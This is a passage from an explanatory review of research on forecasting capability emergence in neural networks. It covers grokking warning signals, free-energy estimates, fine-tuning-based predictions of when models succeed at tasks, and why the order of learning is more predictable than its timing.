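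If the loss surface had no curvature, the order would make no difference. Xu tested the defect on two tasks, translating short commands into sequences of actions and tracking the depth of nested parentheses. The defect rose sharply before generalization in 26 of the 27 runs that generalized. Training changes that increased the defect also sped up generalization, by about 32% on the commands and 50% on the parentheses, so the defect may be connected to the cause of generalization.

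The warning is a poor guide to when generalization will happen, though. At slow learning rates, it came after only 3% to 10% of the steps needed to generalize, so a rise at step 1,000 could mean generalization anywhere between step 10,000 and step 33,000. Xu's fitted formula for the lead time on the command task also fails for slow runs. If a run takes more than about 39,000 steps to generalize, the formula places the warning before training starts, and the slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

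False alarms are another problem. Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), found that the defect also grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never generalized. Those networks would have met one part of Xu's criterion for a warning, a tenfold rise in the defect.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether free energy could explain the delay before a network generalizes. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add modulo 53, and 168 of them generalized. For those 168, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after generalization, calculated the difference in free energy, and compared it with the time the network took to generalize. The relationship had the expected direction but a low R². In a second experiment,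 on toy models of superposition, the slope was positive or negative depending on the method used to detect transitions.

This could not have worked as a forecast anyway, because calculating the difference requires the LLC of the network that has already generalized. The hypothesis also borrows from a law of chemical reaction rates in which speed depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on their difference in energy. Lakkapragada suggests estimating the barrier next.

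The LLC peak that Cullen and colleagues observed during grokking would be hard to use as a warning, because you can recognize a peak only once the LLC has started to fall.

### Forecasts from fine-tuning and past scores

The best advance predictions so far come from task scores and don't measure effective dimension at all. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a task, makes the task's jump in accuracy appear in weaker models. They used this to predict when stronger models would succeed without fine-tuning:

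1. Collect checkpoints of a small model that perform near chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on several different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which accuracy starts to rise.
4. Fit a curve to show how this point moves as the fine-tuning data shrink, and extend it to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

They fitted the curve to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with 3 billion parameters, then compared the prediction with versions that had 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted pretraining loss was within 0.1 nats of the true value. They then removed the strongest checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could work:

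| Task | Compute at which the jump appeared, relative to the models used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats can be large. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, reducing the data term from 0.3 to 0.2 nats takes about three times as much data. A forecast with the maximum allowed error could therefore be wrong by about as much as the method's lead, although many of the actual errors were well below 0.1 nats.

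Snell and colleagues also made a prediction they couldn't check. All the LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, scored close to zero on a difficult set of programming problems. The method predicted that a larger model in the same series would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion.

One reason fine-tuning might help is that it makes the task a much larger share of the training text. This raises the average loss gain ΔL from learning the task, so by the threshold formula less data should be enough. But Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability already there. They also expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent.

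When models can already partly do a task, forecasters can extrapolate from past scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation, a linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

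More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to extend accuracy curves, using earlier accuracies and the losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. A low average error is weak evidence that a method can predict rare jumps. If one task in 50 unexpectedly rose by 40 points, missing that rise completely would add only 0.8 points to the average error.

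### Why order is easier to predict than timing

One view is that finer resolution makes the order of learning predictable, because each regularity becomes worth learning at its own threshold amount of data. The opposing view is that constants, optimization and metrics affect the timing too much for these thresholds to be useful. The threshold formula shows how both views could be partly right.

Two skills with the loss gains from the earlier threshold example, 0.01 and 0.001, have thresholds of about 4,170 and 54,500 examples. If each loss gain could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the first skill's threshold could be anywhere from 1,890 to 9,120 examples, while the second's would still be at least 25,000. Errors of this size therefore can't change the order of the thresholds, though they make the timing uncertain. If the loss gains differed by less than a factor of four,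 the same errors could reverse the order.

Baherwani and colleagues studied an extreme case in which the skills are almost equally difficult. They trained a one-layer transformer on strings of 16 random bits. Each of 16 output bits depended on whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. The network learned the output bits abruptly, in an order that varied with the random seed. This is consistent with the stable order that Liu and colleagues found, because the tasks in Liu's study varied widely in difficulty, from copying text to multistep arithmetic.

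The same experiment suggests that optimization can delay learning until long after the data are sufficient. Learning one output bit lowers the loss by about 0.69 nats per string. Even if learning the bit required 200 more determined parameters, or Δλ = 100, the formula would give a threshold of only about 1,000 strings when c is zero. In the run that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the network learned one bit between steps 2,500 and 3,000, with each step using a batch of strings. When they added the correct attention pattern as a hint, the network learned the task almost immediately.

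The constants seem to matter less than the choice of metric and the random seed. In the same threshold example, changing c from −10 to 10 less than doubled the data needed. In Billa's experiments, switching from log-probability to accuracy changed when a capability appeared by a factor of 3 to 15, and changing the random seed sometimes determined whether a small Pythia model learned the task.

The stable order could have a cause other than resolution. Common tasks might come first because they appear more often in the training data, or easy ones because gradient descent learns them faster. Nobody has yet calculated ΔL and Δλ for a set of language tasks and used them to predict the order in which a new model learns those tasks. Liu and colleagues' tasks would suit this test because many are simple enough to search for in training text.

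The point in training at which a capability appears is more regular when averaged over many runs, as the Pythia results show, so a forecast could give the chance that a model of a certain size will have a capability after a certain amount of training. Zhao and colleagues point out that training many copies of a large model is too expensive, so forecasters would have to estimate that chance for the largest models from smaller ones.
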